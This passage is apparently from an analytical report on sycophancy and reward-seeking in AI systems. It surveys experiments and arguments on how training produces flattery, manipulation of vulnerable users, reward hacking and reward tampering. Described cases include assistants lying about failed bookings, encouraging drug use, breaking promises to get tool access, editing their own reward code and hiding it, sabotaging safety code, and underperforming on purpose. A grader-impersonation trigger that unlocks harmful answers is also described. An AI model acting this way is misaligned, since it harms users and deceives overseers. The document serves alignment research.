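The GPT-4o update of April 2025 is the clearest public case of flattery in a widely used product. OpenAI began releasing it on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began fully restoring the earlier version, which took about a day.

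OpenAI used thumbs ratings as a reward signal in training the update. It also used them, along with side-by-side preferences and usage figures, to judge the trial with a small group of users. A model that had learned to please users in the moment was likely to do well in both training and the trial. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and released the update anyway, which it later called the wrong decision.

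The thumbs data probably wasn't the only cause. OpenAI had also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and said each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI still considers thumbs data useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* quotes Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher, who considers it risky to include the data at all because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

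The two OpenAI posts differ slightly on how new the use of thumbs ratings was. The first describes them as one of the signals the company uses to teach its models, while the longer one says the update added a reward based on them. Either way, the episode fits Cotra's arithmetic fairly well. A flawed signal was given more influence, the model moved towards what the signal rewarded, and the usual checks missed the problem because they shared the flaw.

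The flattery is much weaker evidence that GPT-4o wanted approval, since agreeable habits or a change in the character the model played would also explain it. OpenAI first responded by giving the model new instructions. If they worked, that suggests the flattery was a manner that instructions could override, but a system that wanted its developer's approval would also have followed them.

### Learning whom to deceive

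Williams and colleagues tested the other ways of pleasing people by training on ratings alone, without a main reward signal to limit flattery. They mostly used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already received safety training. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote more than 100,000 opening situations, and language models played the users and rated the replies.

| Setting | Why bad behaviour earned approval | What the assistant learned |
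|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | Users wanted support for a harmful desire | To encourage drug use, theft or violence |
| Booking help | Users couldn't see that the booking had failed | To lie about it, or talk them out of booking |
| Advice on a risky choice | Users who took the risk had a good experience | To leave out the dangers |
| Political questions | Users liked agreement | To endorse even extreme views |

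Before training, the assistant behaved well except in some of the advice cases. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued. In one conversation, a chef who had survived an overdose asked whether to take a little heroin before a critic's visit, and the trained assistant told him it was a great idea.

The advice setting is the closest to changing the person. The assistant learned to steer undecided users towards taking a risk, because those who took it gave higher ratings later in the conversation. In one example, it encouraged a transplant patient to skip a dose of their anti-rejection drug, then congratulated them when they reported feeling free.

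At first, every simulated user rewarded such behaviour. Few real people who ask for help with an addiction want a chatbot to encourage it, so the researchers repeated the therapy experiment with only 2% of users "gameable", meaning they would reward harmful replies. This is the same proportion as the 20 mistakes in 1,000. An assistant that encouraged everyone's worst impulses would gain approval from 20 of every 1,000 users and lose it from the other 980, so it had to learn to tell the two groups apart.

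It did. The assistant could read a short profile of each user, including character traits. The researchers gave it two almost identical versions of a restaurant worker named Mateo, who had shouted at his assistant chef, snapped at his wife and wanted help with his anger. When the profile described him as independent, the assistant praised his courage and offered to explore the causes of his anger. When it described him as gullible, the assistant told him his staff and family were weak and his wife should be more submissive.

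The profiles made vulnerable users unusually easy to identify by describing them as "gullible", a label real users don't come with. But in follow-up tests where half the users were gameable, the assistant could also learn to identify them from arbitrary traits, small differences in the first message, or what the user said next, though this was sometimes slightly harder. Many commercial assistants now remember past conversations. OpenAI has seen cases in which memory made sycophancy worse, but has no evidence that it generally does.

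Paid raters are harder to exploit this way than users who give thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, because a model usually has no information about the individual who will rate it. It can learn only the weaknesses that raters share on average. Cotra's argument makes this advantage of paid raters easy to overlook.

### Safeguards that hid the problem

The researchers first tried mixing ordinary safety examples into every round of training. This did little to reduce the harm, even when the examples made up three-quarters of the data, but it did improve the test results. In the therapy setting, where all users were gameable, the assistant trained with safety data scored 0.06 on a standard sycophancy test, compared with 0.14 for the original model. It still encouraged users to do dangerous things.

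The assistant that targeted only 2% of users scored 0.13 on the same test, about the same as before training. The test contained none of the cues that set off its bad behaviour, so a developer who relied on the test would have missed that behaviour.

The other safeguard was a second model that read each conversation and removed harmful ones from the training data. The researchers tried having it judge harm using a general instruction, a list of principles and a five-point scale. They also tried using the harmful conversations as examples of what to avoid. Filtering often helped, but no version was clearly best. In the therapy and political settings, the filter removed most of the obviously harmful conversations, and the assistant learned to behave harmfully from the borderline ones that remained.

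In the booking setting, filtering stopped the assistant from lying about reservations but led it to hide failed bookings more subtly. One user wanted a weekend pass to a film festival but worried that reading subtitles would be tiring. When the booking tool failed, an assistant trained without the filter invented the details of a pass and offered to book it. The one trained with the filter agreed that subtitles can be tiring and suggested trying a shorter film first, without telling the user about the failure.

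Training could have produced the assistant's new way of getting approval even if the assistant didn't want approval. The filter that blocked the first way operated during training, so training could have found another by trying many replies and strengthening the ones that scored well. A better test would take the assistant that had learned to lie and, without training it further, tell it that users will check their bookings immediately. An assistant that wanted approval should switch to something else, such as discouraging the booking or admitting the failure, while one that only had a habit of reporting success should keep lying.

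The harmful behaviour carried over to related situations and often to quite different ones, which suggests that the assistant had learned something broader than a set of separate tricks. That could be a wish for approval, but it could equally be a rule such as "support whatever this person is inclined to do". The researchers also let trained assistants write private reasoning before they answered. Some of it looked like deliberate manipulation, but most of it was distorted justification for what training had rewarded. People rationalise their habits in much the same way, and private reasoning may be a poor guide to what produced the answer.

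The researchers thought it would be costly and possibly unethical to expose real people to assistants like these. They defended the simulation by arguing that only a small share of real users would need to behave like the simulated ones. They pointed to a study by Wen and colleagues (2024), in which real people judged models' answers and training on human feedback had similar effects in less dangerous situations. They also noted that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm occurred on some of the few platforms publicly known to train on user feedback. This suggests that the training may have contributed, but those platforms may also attract more vulnerable people.

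Perez and colleagues (2022) and Sharma and colleagues (2023) found that language models tend to agree with users, and that training on human feedback may contribute. But according to Williams and colleagues, it remains unclear how much of this tendency was already present after pretraining. Their experiment avoids this problem by comparing the same model before and after approval training. It leaves little doubt that such training can produce manipulation, but it doesn't show that the manipulation serves an aim.

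### Approval in people

Many people want others to approve of them, and this often makes them behave better. Steven Byrnes, who studies how brain-like AI might work, argues that the human brain has an innate drive of this kind, which he calls approval reward. His *Social drives 2* connects it to how people enforce norms and pursue status. He thinks the drive is very weak in sociopaths, which makes it tempting to build into an AI.

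On Byrnes's account, approval reward, unlike a thumbs-up, depends on what a person believes others think or would think, so it can work when nobody is watching. Someone who gets away with a lie may still wince at the thought of a friend finding out. In the 20 cases where raters are wrong, that person gets the rating but also imagines what the raters would say if they knew, while a chatbot trained on thumbs-ups gets only the rating.

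Approval can support bad norms as easily as good ones. A commenter on Byrnes's essay pointed out that people punish harmless offences, such as wearing the wrong clothes, and argued that approval could keep such a norm going but that something else must have started it. Byrnes replied that social patterns first arise for other reasons and then become part of what people want. If that's right, an AI with a similar drive would get much of its morality from the people whose approval it sought.

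Byrnes strongly doubts that the drive would work in a very capable AI, although he knows of no proof that it couldn't. People are fairly good at noticing when someone is trying to impress them, and nobody can simply edit their own brain to feel admired, but an AI might be able to fool the people around it or change the part of itself that registers approval. The drive can go wrong even in humans, and Byrnes mentions that people might become addicted to sycophantic digital friends.

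Byrnes also suggests why people want approval for its own sake. A perfect planner who needed allies would seek approval only when it was useful. Humans often fail to do what would help them later, so wanting to fit in gives them a reason to act now. A very capable AI wouldn't need that extra motivation. If Byrnes is right, developers can't expect a humanlike wish for approval to appear just because it is useful, and would have to build it deliberately.

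### Approval as a yardstick

Paul Christiano, who helped develop training on human feedback, proposed a different use of approval in a 2014 essay, *Approval-directed agents*. His agent estimates how highly its overseer would rate each possible action after thinking about it at length. It then takes the action with the highest estimate, without trying to bring about the overseer's approval.

The difference matters when an action would change the overseer. Suppose an agent could either do its job honestly or drug the overseer so that they adore everything it does. The ratings below are invented.

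| Action | Overseer's rating of the action beforehand | Overseer's approval afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Do the job honestly | 8 | 8 |
| Drug the overseer | 0 | 10 |

Suppose an agent can either do its job or give its overseer a drug that makes the overseer approve of it. An agent that wants approval would give the drug. Christiano's agent would do the job, because it chooses the action the overseer would rate highest when considering it beforehand, and the overseer would rate being drugged very low. This agent needn't have approval as a goal at all.

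Christiano's proposal doesn't correct the overseer's mistakes. If the overseer would rate flattery highly, the agent flatters. An overseer also can't easily judge actions that depend on knowledge they lack, so Christiano suggested letting them consult AI assistants as they deliberate. Training the agent on ratings also carries a risk, because it rewards estimates that match the ratings people give, and a network could estimate those well while wanting the ratings themselves. Christiano describes a safer way to use approval, but training has to produce a system that uses it that way.

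### Approval one step at a time

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) turned a similar idea into a training method called MONA (myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval). Ordinary reinforcement learning can credit an early action for rewards that arrive later. MONA credits each action only for its immediate reward and for an overseer's judgement of how useful the action looks for the future. The system still has a reason to take sensible long-term steps, but that reason comes from the overseer's foresight rather than from what later happens.

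In one MONA experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Its reward depended on whether the program passed the model's own tests. Suppose the program passes thorough tests 60% of the time and trivial ones 100% of the time. Ordinary training credits the tests with the later pass, so it favours trivial tests by 1.0 to 0.6. Suppose also that an overseer scores thorough tests 0.8 and trivial ones 0.2. MONA rewards the tests only by the overseer's score, so it favours thorough tests.

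The real results followed this pattern. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were easy to pass, and its programs got worse by an independent measure even as its reward rose. Under MONA, it didn't learn to do this. The researchers found similar differences in two other tasks. In a loan-review task, ordinary training led a model to secretly pass on information about applicants despite a restriction. In a simple grid world, it led an agent to block a camera so that it could collect more reward than its designers intended.

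MONA should help most with attempts to change the person. In Williams and colleagues' advice setting, encouraging a risky choice increased the model's reward partly because the user gave higher ratings afterwards. MONA would remove the credit for those later ratings, and a competent overseer would give the encouragement a low score. MONA offers much less protection in the therapy and political settings, where each conversation consisted of a single reply and the user rated it immediately. It also rewards flattery if the person giving the approval likes being flattered.

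Shorter credit can also make the system miss plans that are better than any the overseer would endorse, because the overseer has to recognise a good step before seeing where it leads. And rewarding one step at a time doesn't guarantee that the system's goals will extend only one step ahead, just as rewarding an agent for getting coins didn't guarantee that it would pursue coins.

After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That could catch advice that users like at first but later regret. But if developers train directly on satisfaction measured after months, they also reward an assistant for whatever it did to users in those months, including making them dependent on it. MONA avoids that incentive by having an overseer predict the regret, which works only if the overseer can foresee it.

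## Whether systems come to pursue the recorded score instead

An assistant trained on thumbs-ups gets its reward from a number in a log. Normally the number is there because a person pressed a button, but a fault could make the log record a thumbs-up for every conversation, whatever the user pressed. The fault wouldn't make anyone like the assistant's replies, so an assistant whose goal was people's approval would keep trying to please them, while one whose goal was the recorded number would have no reason to.

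A system that pursues people's approval needs people, even if it flatters or manipulates them to get it. If it pursues the recorded score instead, it needs only the log where scores are kept, and people matter to it only as long as they are the easiest way to fill that log.

### Paper in front of the camera

Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argued in *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward* (2022) that a capable enough agent would probably pursue the recorded score rather than what it measures. They imagine a box that measures how well the world is going and shows the result on a screen as a number between 0 and 1. A camera reads the screen and sends the number to the agent as its reward.

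Two explanations fit all of the agent's past rewards: reward is the number the box shows, or it is the number the camera records. The agent could test them by putting a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. If the reward jumps to 1, the agent does best by keeping the paper there and making sure nobody takes it away. The argument is much the same if the box is replaced by a person typing in ratings.

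Some invented numbers show why the experiment can be worth running. Suppose the agent expects to earn 0.8 a day from honest work over the next 1,000 days, and the experiment takes one day. If the camera determines the reward, using the paper earns 0.2 a day more than work does, or 200 in total. If the box determines the reward, the agent loses at most one day's 0.8. The experiment is therefore worth running if the agent thinks there is more than about a 0.4% chance that the camera determines the reward. An agent maximizing only today's reward would need to be 80% sure.

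The argument needs several assumptions:

- The agent is at least as good as people at forming theories about its surroundings.
- It understands what it could learn from an experiment, and plans accordingly.
- It has no strong built-in preference for the box theory.
- The experiment is cheap.
- An agent with enough ways to act could take control of its reward, and a sufficiently advanced one could beat the people trying to stop it.

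Cohen and his co-authors point out that the argument would not apply to some designs, such as systems that imitate people or plan only over short periods.

The main objection, as Turner argued, is that a trained network needn't represent reward at all. Cohen's agent receives its reward as an observation and chooses actions by predicting it. But a language model in ordinary training never receives its score, which is only used to change its weights, and after release there is usually no score to predict. The assumption about built-in preferences is also doubtful for a language model, because it has learned a lot about helping people before it gets any reward and might well favour the theory that the goal is to help them.

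This objection does not apply to any network that does choose its actions by what it expects a grader to reward. Researchers can now partly measure whether training produces such networks.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A model that seeks reward and a model that aims at what its designers intended can behave identically in training. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguished the two by changing what models believed about the grader. Their study, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, was a joint project of OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception.

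The researchers used a language model to write thousands of documents, such as news articles, memos and style guides, about a fictional situation. In one set, OpenAI's automatic code grader rewards list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in Python), while users prefer ordinary loops. A second set reverses this. The researchers trained one copy of a model to predict the first set and another to predict the second, then asked both to write code. If each copy uses the style that its documents say the grader rewards, the model is more sensitive to the grader than to the users.

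The documents describe what each party likes but never show an AI acting on it, so a model can't copy its behaviour from them. They also have to give the grader a preference that conflicts with another party's. In early trials, which gave only one party's preference, a model that the researchers had trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required list comprehensions, inferred that the leadership must support EU law, and wrote list comprehensions. A model whose goal was to please users could likewise infer users' preferences from the grader's, and would then look like a reward-seeker.

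Telling a model in a prompt what the grader likes works less well, because the model may treat the statement as false or as part of a test. When a prompt gave GPT-5.5 a choice between code the grader was said to like and code users were said to prefer, it treated the choice as a test and wrote the code for users.

The measure is a difference in log-odds:

gap = logit(rate of a feature when the grader wants it) − logit(rate when the grader wants the opposite), where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

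In both conditions, the other party wants the opposite of what the grader wants. A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. In log-odds, changes near 0% and 100% count for more. A rise from 90% to 99% adds 2.4, while a rise from 50% to 59% adds about 0.36.

To check the measure, the researchers trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the measure correctly identified whom each version was trained to please every time. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers think the training worked least well on this version, and the original model already leaned towards the grader. That explanation is plausible, but it also means we can conclude little from a small gap in the grader's favour alone.

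### What changed during o3's training

The main experiment used four checkpoints, or saved snapshots, of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, taken during reinforcement learning aimed at capabilities and before any safety training. The researchers made 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three features of coding style, two directions and the six possible pairs of four parties (the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law). They then tested the copies on 14 sets of coding tasks.

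Averaged over those tasks, the grader's lead over each of the other parties (users, leadership and EU law) grew from the earliest checkpoint to the latest. The gaps among those three changed comparatively little, so the model didn't simply become more responsive to everyone's wishes. The increase in the grader's lead was clear on short Python tasks and smaller or uncertain on some others.

Coding style is harmless, so the researchers also tested honesty. The model needs a restricted tool to finish a task. To get access, it must first promise a supervisor that it won't use the tool. One set of documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other set reversed this. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

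| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

In the 9% condition, the late model mostly kept its promise even though the documents said that leadership wanted the task finished. This makes the result hard to explain as the model using any excuse to finish its work. A test in which the model could falsify regulatory reports showed a similar pattern, with a small gap early and a large one late.

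In one transcript, which the researchers picked as a clear example, the late model noted that leadership treats a broken commitment as a failure. It then considered whether the grader would pass an honest report that the task was impossible. It concluded that the grader runs unit tests, which would fail, so it made the promise and broke it.

Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding problems by changing the tests, a form of reward hacking (getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the grading). On list comprehensions, the original gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 33 percentage points, and the version that had learned to cheat shifted by 86. For Kimi K2.5, the average shift rose from 2 points to 15. The documents were about coding style and didn't mention the models' methods of cheating, so the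 models had apparently learned something broader than those methods.

The results are limited because they come from one training run of one family of models, and the tasks were mostly short. The o3 checkpoints had received no safety training, so they differ from the model OpenAI released. Training a model on documents might also change more than the intended belief. Both sets of honesty documents probably made honesty more prominent, since each lowered the early checkpoint's rate of broken promises well below where it started. Comparing the two columns of the table is therefore safer than reading much into either alone. The researchers also needed many attempts to get the method working, so finding no gap in a new model could mean either that the model doesn't seek reward or that the documents failed.

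The researchers define "reward-seeking" narrowly, as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about the grader in a particular kind of task. Reward-seeking in this sense rules out Turner's case, a network that earns reward without thinking about it. But it doesn't show whether the model wants the score for its own sake, or whether it would still want it in a situation unlike a coding test.

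The most interesting result for this report may be that the model's pull towards users, compared with leadership or EU law, hardly grew during this training. If the training produced any motive, it was about the grader, which was a program.

### Thinking about whoever gives the marks

The o3 checkpoints also wrote about grading in their chain of thought, the reasoning a model produces before it answers. In a March 2026 post, OpenAI called this "metagaming", meaning reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the scenario the model has been given. It became more common during the same capabilities training, both in tests of good behaviour and on hard engineering problems. In one test, the share of reasoning that mentioned grading rose steadily while the reasoning stayed about the same length, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the rise.

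In one test, the model had answered a private survey about its wish for power, and a safety board then asked for a copy. In its reasoning, the model considered which answers would earn the final reward and wrote, "But we only care about grade for this conversation." If that sentence describes its aim, the aim doesn't extend past the end of the episode, which is also true of Carlsmith's reward-on-the-episode seeker.

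*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, the OpenAI blog's account of the document experiments, describes an even simpler case. A user asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of data after the request described a grader that rewarded even ones. A late checkpoint reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4.

What a model writes about its grader still doesn't reliably predict what it will do. OpenAI found metagaming alongside both good and bad behaviour. In the survey test, reasoning about oversight and reward increased during training, but the rate of bad behaviour ended close to where it began.

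Safety training had mixed effects on the final o3. In a test that tempts a model to falsify logs, metagaming fell from 54.9% of samples to 2.7%, and bad behaviour from 95.2% to 0.7%. On an impossible coding task, metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%. OpenAI doesn't know whether the improvement on the log test means the model had better motives or had stopped writing down its thoughts about the grader.

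Other companies' models do this too. Højmark and colleagues collect several findings from 2026:

- Early in training, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader would probably check and adjusted its answers accordingly. A monitor that reads the network's internal activity also found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading.
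- A Claude Mythos model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task. It then handed in a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score might look suspicious.
- METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, recorded a higher rate of detected cheating for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than for any other public model it had tested in the same set-up.
- Claude Fable 5 represents environments that are easy to exploit differently from those that aren't, and the difference grows during training. When researchers suppressed its internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its training reward fell.

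Of these results, the Fable 5 result comes closest to showing an aim and not just a set of habits, because it concerns something inside the network that affects what the model does. But representing the grader isn't the same as wanting a high score. A student who hates exams still keeps track of what will be on them, and would do worse if they forgot.

### A stranger who claims to be the grader

If a model cares what its grader thinks, a user might get it to misbehave by claiming to be the grader. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained a model on which that claim worked almost perfectly.

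Their main experiments tested whether a model trained to have good character keeps it when reinforcement learning rewards breaking its rules. They first trained gpt-oss-20b, a small open reasoning model, to follow a written constitution with rules that included avoiding harm, being honest and never gaming an evaluation. They then rewarded some models for fully answering harmful requests reworded as mathematics problems, and penalised them for answering the same requests written in plain language. They trained others on coding tasks where cheating could earn reward.

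Character training slowed the harmful behaviour but didn't prevent it. After 60 rounds of training, the original gpt-oss-20b gave harmful answers to 82% of new requests worded as mathematics, up from 8%, while the models with a constitution had reached 60%. After 120 rounds, the two rates were nearly equal.

A further experiment replaced the mathematics with a paragraph in which the user claims to be one of the people who grade the model, to give low marks for cautious answers, and to want the conversation kept secret. Training rewarded complete answers to harmful requests only when the requests came with this paragraph. Before training, the model gave no harmful answers to the test requests, with or without the paragraph. By the end, it gave harmful answers to 96% of requests with the paragraph and under 1% of requests without it.

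Before 94% of its harmful answers, the model gave the grader's liking for full answers as a reason to comply. This looks like strong evidence of reward-seeking, but the reasoning may be little more than an explanation that fitted a learned response. Training had rewarded the model for responding to the paragraph, and mathematical wording had also worked as a cue, with no mention of a grader. The models with a constitution explained their answers to the mathematics requests differently. Before 92% of the harmful ones, they argued that their rules didn't apply, for example because a prison knife is "just a small weapon".

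The content of the claim did matter to some extent. A paraphrase without the original key words also led to harmful answers, while versions in which the user denied being a grader worked less well. So the model had learned something about the meaning of the paragraph as well as its wording. To test whether graders have a special influence, one could repeat the training with a paragraph about something irrelevant, such as the user's work as a plumber. If the model learned to obey graders much faster than plumbers, that would suggest it already had some wish to please graders. Khursheed and colleagues ran their experiment only once, on the original gpt-oss-20b, so we don't know from it whether a model with a trained character would resist the claim for longer.

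The coding results are better evidence of how far such a motive extends. On one benchmark of problems whose tests contradict the task, so that a model can pass only by cheating, gpt-oss-20b's cheating rate rose from 3% to 38%. The models with a rule against gaming evaluations also learned to cheat, and mixing in conversations that rewarded following the rule didn't help. On short writing tasks, however, those models still gamed the grading only about half as often as gpt-oss-20b. Whatever they had learned about scores affected their behavior much more in code than in conversation.

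### When cheating spreads

Some researchers worry that a model rewarded for small tricks will move on to interfering with the reward itself. Denison and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, using an older Claude model. They trained it on a series of tasks that it could game, first by flattering users about their political views and later by altering a checklist to hide unfinished work. They then gave it a task in which it could edit the code that calculated its reward, which it had never been able to do in training.

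The model edited the code in 45 of 32,768 trials (about 0.14%), and in seven of those it also tried to hide what it had done. A version that had only learned to be helpful never edited the code in 100,000 trials. Anthropic presented the study as a controlled demonstration of how gaming could, in principle, lead to something worse.

The series started with pleasing a person and ended with changing a record, so in at least a few trials the model behaved as if it wanted the recorded score rather than the approval. But a model that wanted reward and could write it in directly would probably do so in far more than 0.14% of trials. If the training produced a wish for reward, it hardly ever affected what the model did. A loose habit of changing any file that keeps the model from passing would explain the result about as well.

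In November 2025 Anthropic published a more worrying study, *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, by MacDiarmid and colleagues. They gave a model documents about ways to cheat on coding tests, then trained it on coding environments from Anthropic's own training that they knew were vulnerable to cheating. Once the model learned to cheat, it also behaved worse in situations unrelated to passing the tests. For example, when the researchers asked it to write code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. It also reasoned about hiding bad intentions.

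A simple wish for a high score doesn't explain the sabotage of safety code very well, because the sabotage earned the model nothing. It is easier to explain if the model inferred from its own cheating what sort of character it was, and then behaved as that character would. This fits the persona account of Marks and colleagues, discussed earlier.

Another of Anthropic's results supports this. When the prompts in training said that cheating was acceptable in this setting, the model cheated just as much but most of the wider misconduct disappeared. The model was still getting its reward by cheating, so the difference must have come from what the cheating meant in context. (The remedy seems to depend on how developers apply it. Khursheed and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which documents that described cheating as acceptable failed to stop the spread.)

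The spread may also depend on the model. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained Kimi K2.5 and gpt-oss-120b on varied coding tasks that allowed cheating. Both models learned to cheat, also cheated on tasks built quite differently, and sought reward more than before. gpt-oss-120b often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning. But neither model developed the severe misconduct seen in Anthropic's study. A reader commenting on their post noted that gpt-oss models had shown little of this kind of spread in other experiments too, and wanted to see other models tried. Khursheed and colleagues also found almost no severe wider misconduct, using a smaller gpt-oss model and some of the same tasks.

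So a model can become more of a reward-seeker without becoming malicious, and Anthropic's model became malicious in ways that didn't serve its reward. Reward-seeking and malice look like separate results of training, and only reward-seeking is a goal about the score. Writers often combine the two by treating reward hacking as one process that leads to disaster.

Some evidence also comes from outside these experiments. In August 2026, METR judged that the OpenAI agents that attacked the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the scorer worked.

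### A goal, a habit or a means

Three explanations fit much of this evidence. Training may have given these models a lasting goal of getting high scores, a habit of trying to satisfy the grader in settings that resemble training, or some other goal that high scores help to protect.

The argument for a lasting wish is that the behaviour depends on the model's beliefs and isn't tied to particular actions. If the model were following a fixed rule such as "always finish the task", reading that graders reward honesty wouldn't reverse its behaviour, but in the late o3 checkpoint it mostly did. The models that had learned to cheat on tests also became more sensitive to the grader's taste in coding style, which is a different skill. We would expect this if training had strengthened a general strategy of finding out what the grader wants and doing it.

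But a lasting goal should also show up in situations unlike training, and the evidence for that is much weaker. In samples of real use, OpenAI confirmed metagaming in about 0.01% of internal conversations with its coding tool Codex and about 0.03% of the assistant's turns in ChatGPT. These figures include only metagaming that the models wrote down, but they are far below the 58.3% measured for the released o3 on an impossible coding task.

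The habit reading explains this contrast, and also why Khursheed's models cheated readily in code but less readily in prose. But "habit" sounds mechanical, and on a task that looked graded, the late checkpoint worked out what the grader would reward and chose its actions to match. That is much like having a goal for the length of the task. Similarly, people who are competitive only when they play cards still want to win those games.

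If a model pursues the recorded score out of habit in settings that look graded, the risk depends on how many settings look graded to it. An agent that spends weeks fixing software is doing work much like its training tasks, and it may be unable to tell the two apart reliably. OpenAI found that o3's reasoning mixed up training and evaluation. The habit reading is therefore reassuring about casual conversation, but less so about the long technical projects for which companies increasingly use these systems.

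The third reading is that models seek high scores as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to their goals. Højmark and colleagues say their method can't detect the difference, because both kinds of system do what they think the grader rewards whenever a grader is present. A few results point to this reading. In one of OpenAI's tests, a high score on a quiz would block the model's release. Reasoning about evaluation increased over training in this version, but not in a version where a low score would block release. The final o3 underperformed on purpose in 10.8% of samples, up from 1.7% before safety training, and OpenAI thinks the consequences for its release were at least part of the reason. A system that wanted only its score on the quiz would have tried to do well. The Mythos model that spoiled its own solution to avoid suspicion also gave up some of its score, though perhaps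 only because it expected a grader to reject a perfect one.

Other results don't fit well with the idea that these systems collect high scores to protect a hidden plan. A system with such a plan would have good reason not to answer 4 when a user asked for an odd number, since anyone who saw the answer would know something was wrong. That answer looks more like the work of a model that pursues the immediate score with little planning beyond it. OpenAI also found no sign of a malicious character in the o3 checkpoints, and their reasoning often didn't make clear why they misbehaved.

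A variation on the document method might help separate a final goal from an instrumental one. One set of documents could describe a grader whose scores developers use to decide how to change the model, and another set could describe a grader whose scores go into a file that nobody uses. A system that wants a high score for its own sake should work equally hard for both graders, while a system that wants to protect some other goal should care only about the scores that developers use.

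On present evidence, the habit reading is the most convincing for released models, though the habit involves real planning. The late o3 checkpoint is a better candidate for something stronger than habit, but it was partway through training, and later stages changed its behaviour a great deal in some tests and hardly at all in others. Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to grow as companies use more reinforcement learning and models learn more about their own situation. Their one training run supports that expectation but doesn't show that the trend will hold elsewhere.

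A single model could also have both kinds of motive. Højmark and colleagues suggest that a model might rely on rules of thumb about satisfying users in ordinary chat, and reason about graders on tasks that resemble its coding training. Its goals would then be about people in one setting and only about a test file in the other. None of these experiments tests what a model does when the two motives conflict in a conversation, where the user prefers one kind of answer and a different kind scores higher in the log. The document method could test that fairly directly, by teaching one copy of a chat model that the company's log rewards long replies while users prefer short ones, and teaching another copy the reverse.

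## What a powerful system with such a goal would do with people

Suppose a system that wanted people's approval ran factories and laboratories, and nobody could stop it. It could keep pleasing people as they are, change them to make them easier to please, or build something else to give it approval. What happened to people would depend on what the system counted as a person and as approval.

### Smiling faces

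In *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001), Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, suggested rewarding machines for signs of human happiness. He thought a very intelligent machine would find loopholes in any list of laws, so he wanted it to love people instead. Simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build this ability permanently into more intelligent machines and use it to reward them. Developers now use reward models in much the same way, except that these learn from people's choices instead of their faces.

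Hibbard foresaw some of the problems. A machine that maximised average happiness might let unhappy people die. If three people have happiness scores of 9, 8 and 1, the average is 6, and it rises to 8.5 when the third person dies. He later proposed giving the dead the lowest possible score. If that score is 0, the average falls to about 5.7 when the third person dies, so the death no longer raises it. He also worried that machines which wanted our company would force it on us, so he suggested rewarding machines when people *want* to be with them. But a powerful enough machine could earn that reward by changing what people want.

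Yudkowsky attacked the plan on a mailing list in 2003, saying that a drug that causes euphoria would satisfy such a machine, as would "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins". He argued that the machine would seem to work until it had the power to replace people. Hibbard (2003), in *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, replied that this describes a crude reflex, whereas an intelligent mind predicts the long-term effects of its actions. He argued that such a mind would learn that people are happy when they have loving families, freedom and meaningful work, and unhappy when they are lonely or addicted to drugs. He added that he loved the sound of happiness in his wife's voice but had never thought of replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

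By 2006 the example had changed from mannequins to smiley faces. Yudkowsky asked in a draft book chapter whether Hibbard's machine would cover the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiley faces. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) argued that this scenario was contradictory because it assumed a machine smart enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley face from a human one.

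If one part of a machine recognises faces and another supplies the reward, the machine could distinguish a molecular smiley from a person and still get its reward from making the smiley. Similarly, people enjoy diet drinks even though they know the drinks contain no sugar. The 2001 design allows this because a simple machine learns the reward and engineers then freeze it, while the rest of the machine becomes more intelligent.

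Today's language models can easily explain why a drawing of a smile isn't a happy person, so Hibbard was right that an AI could recognise the difference. But a reward model can give nonsense a high score even if the assistant being trained can easily recognise it as nonsense.

Hibbard himself gave up the frozen design. In a 2004 paper, which he quotes in *Two draft papers* (2006), he proposed that the machine should keep learning what humans and happiness look like, and that the people it currently recognised as human should correct it. His reason differed from Yudkowsky's. He expected people to take on new physical forms one day and wanted the machine to keep recognising them. In a second message under the same title, Hibbard asked Yudkowsky either to show that reinforcement learning must fail in general or to attack a strong version of the plan. In that version, the machine would recognise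 people as accurately as any human, give unhappiness more weight than happiness, and model what makes each person happy in the long run.

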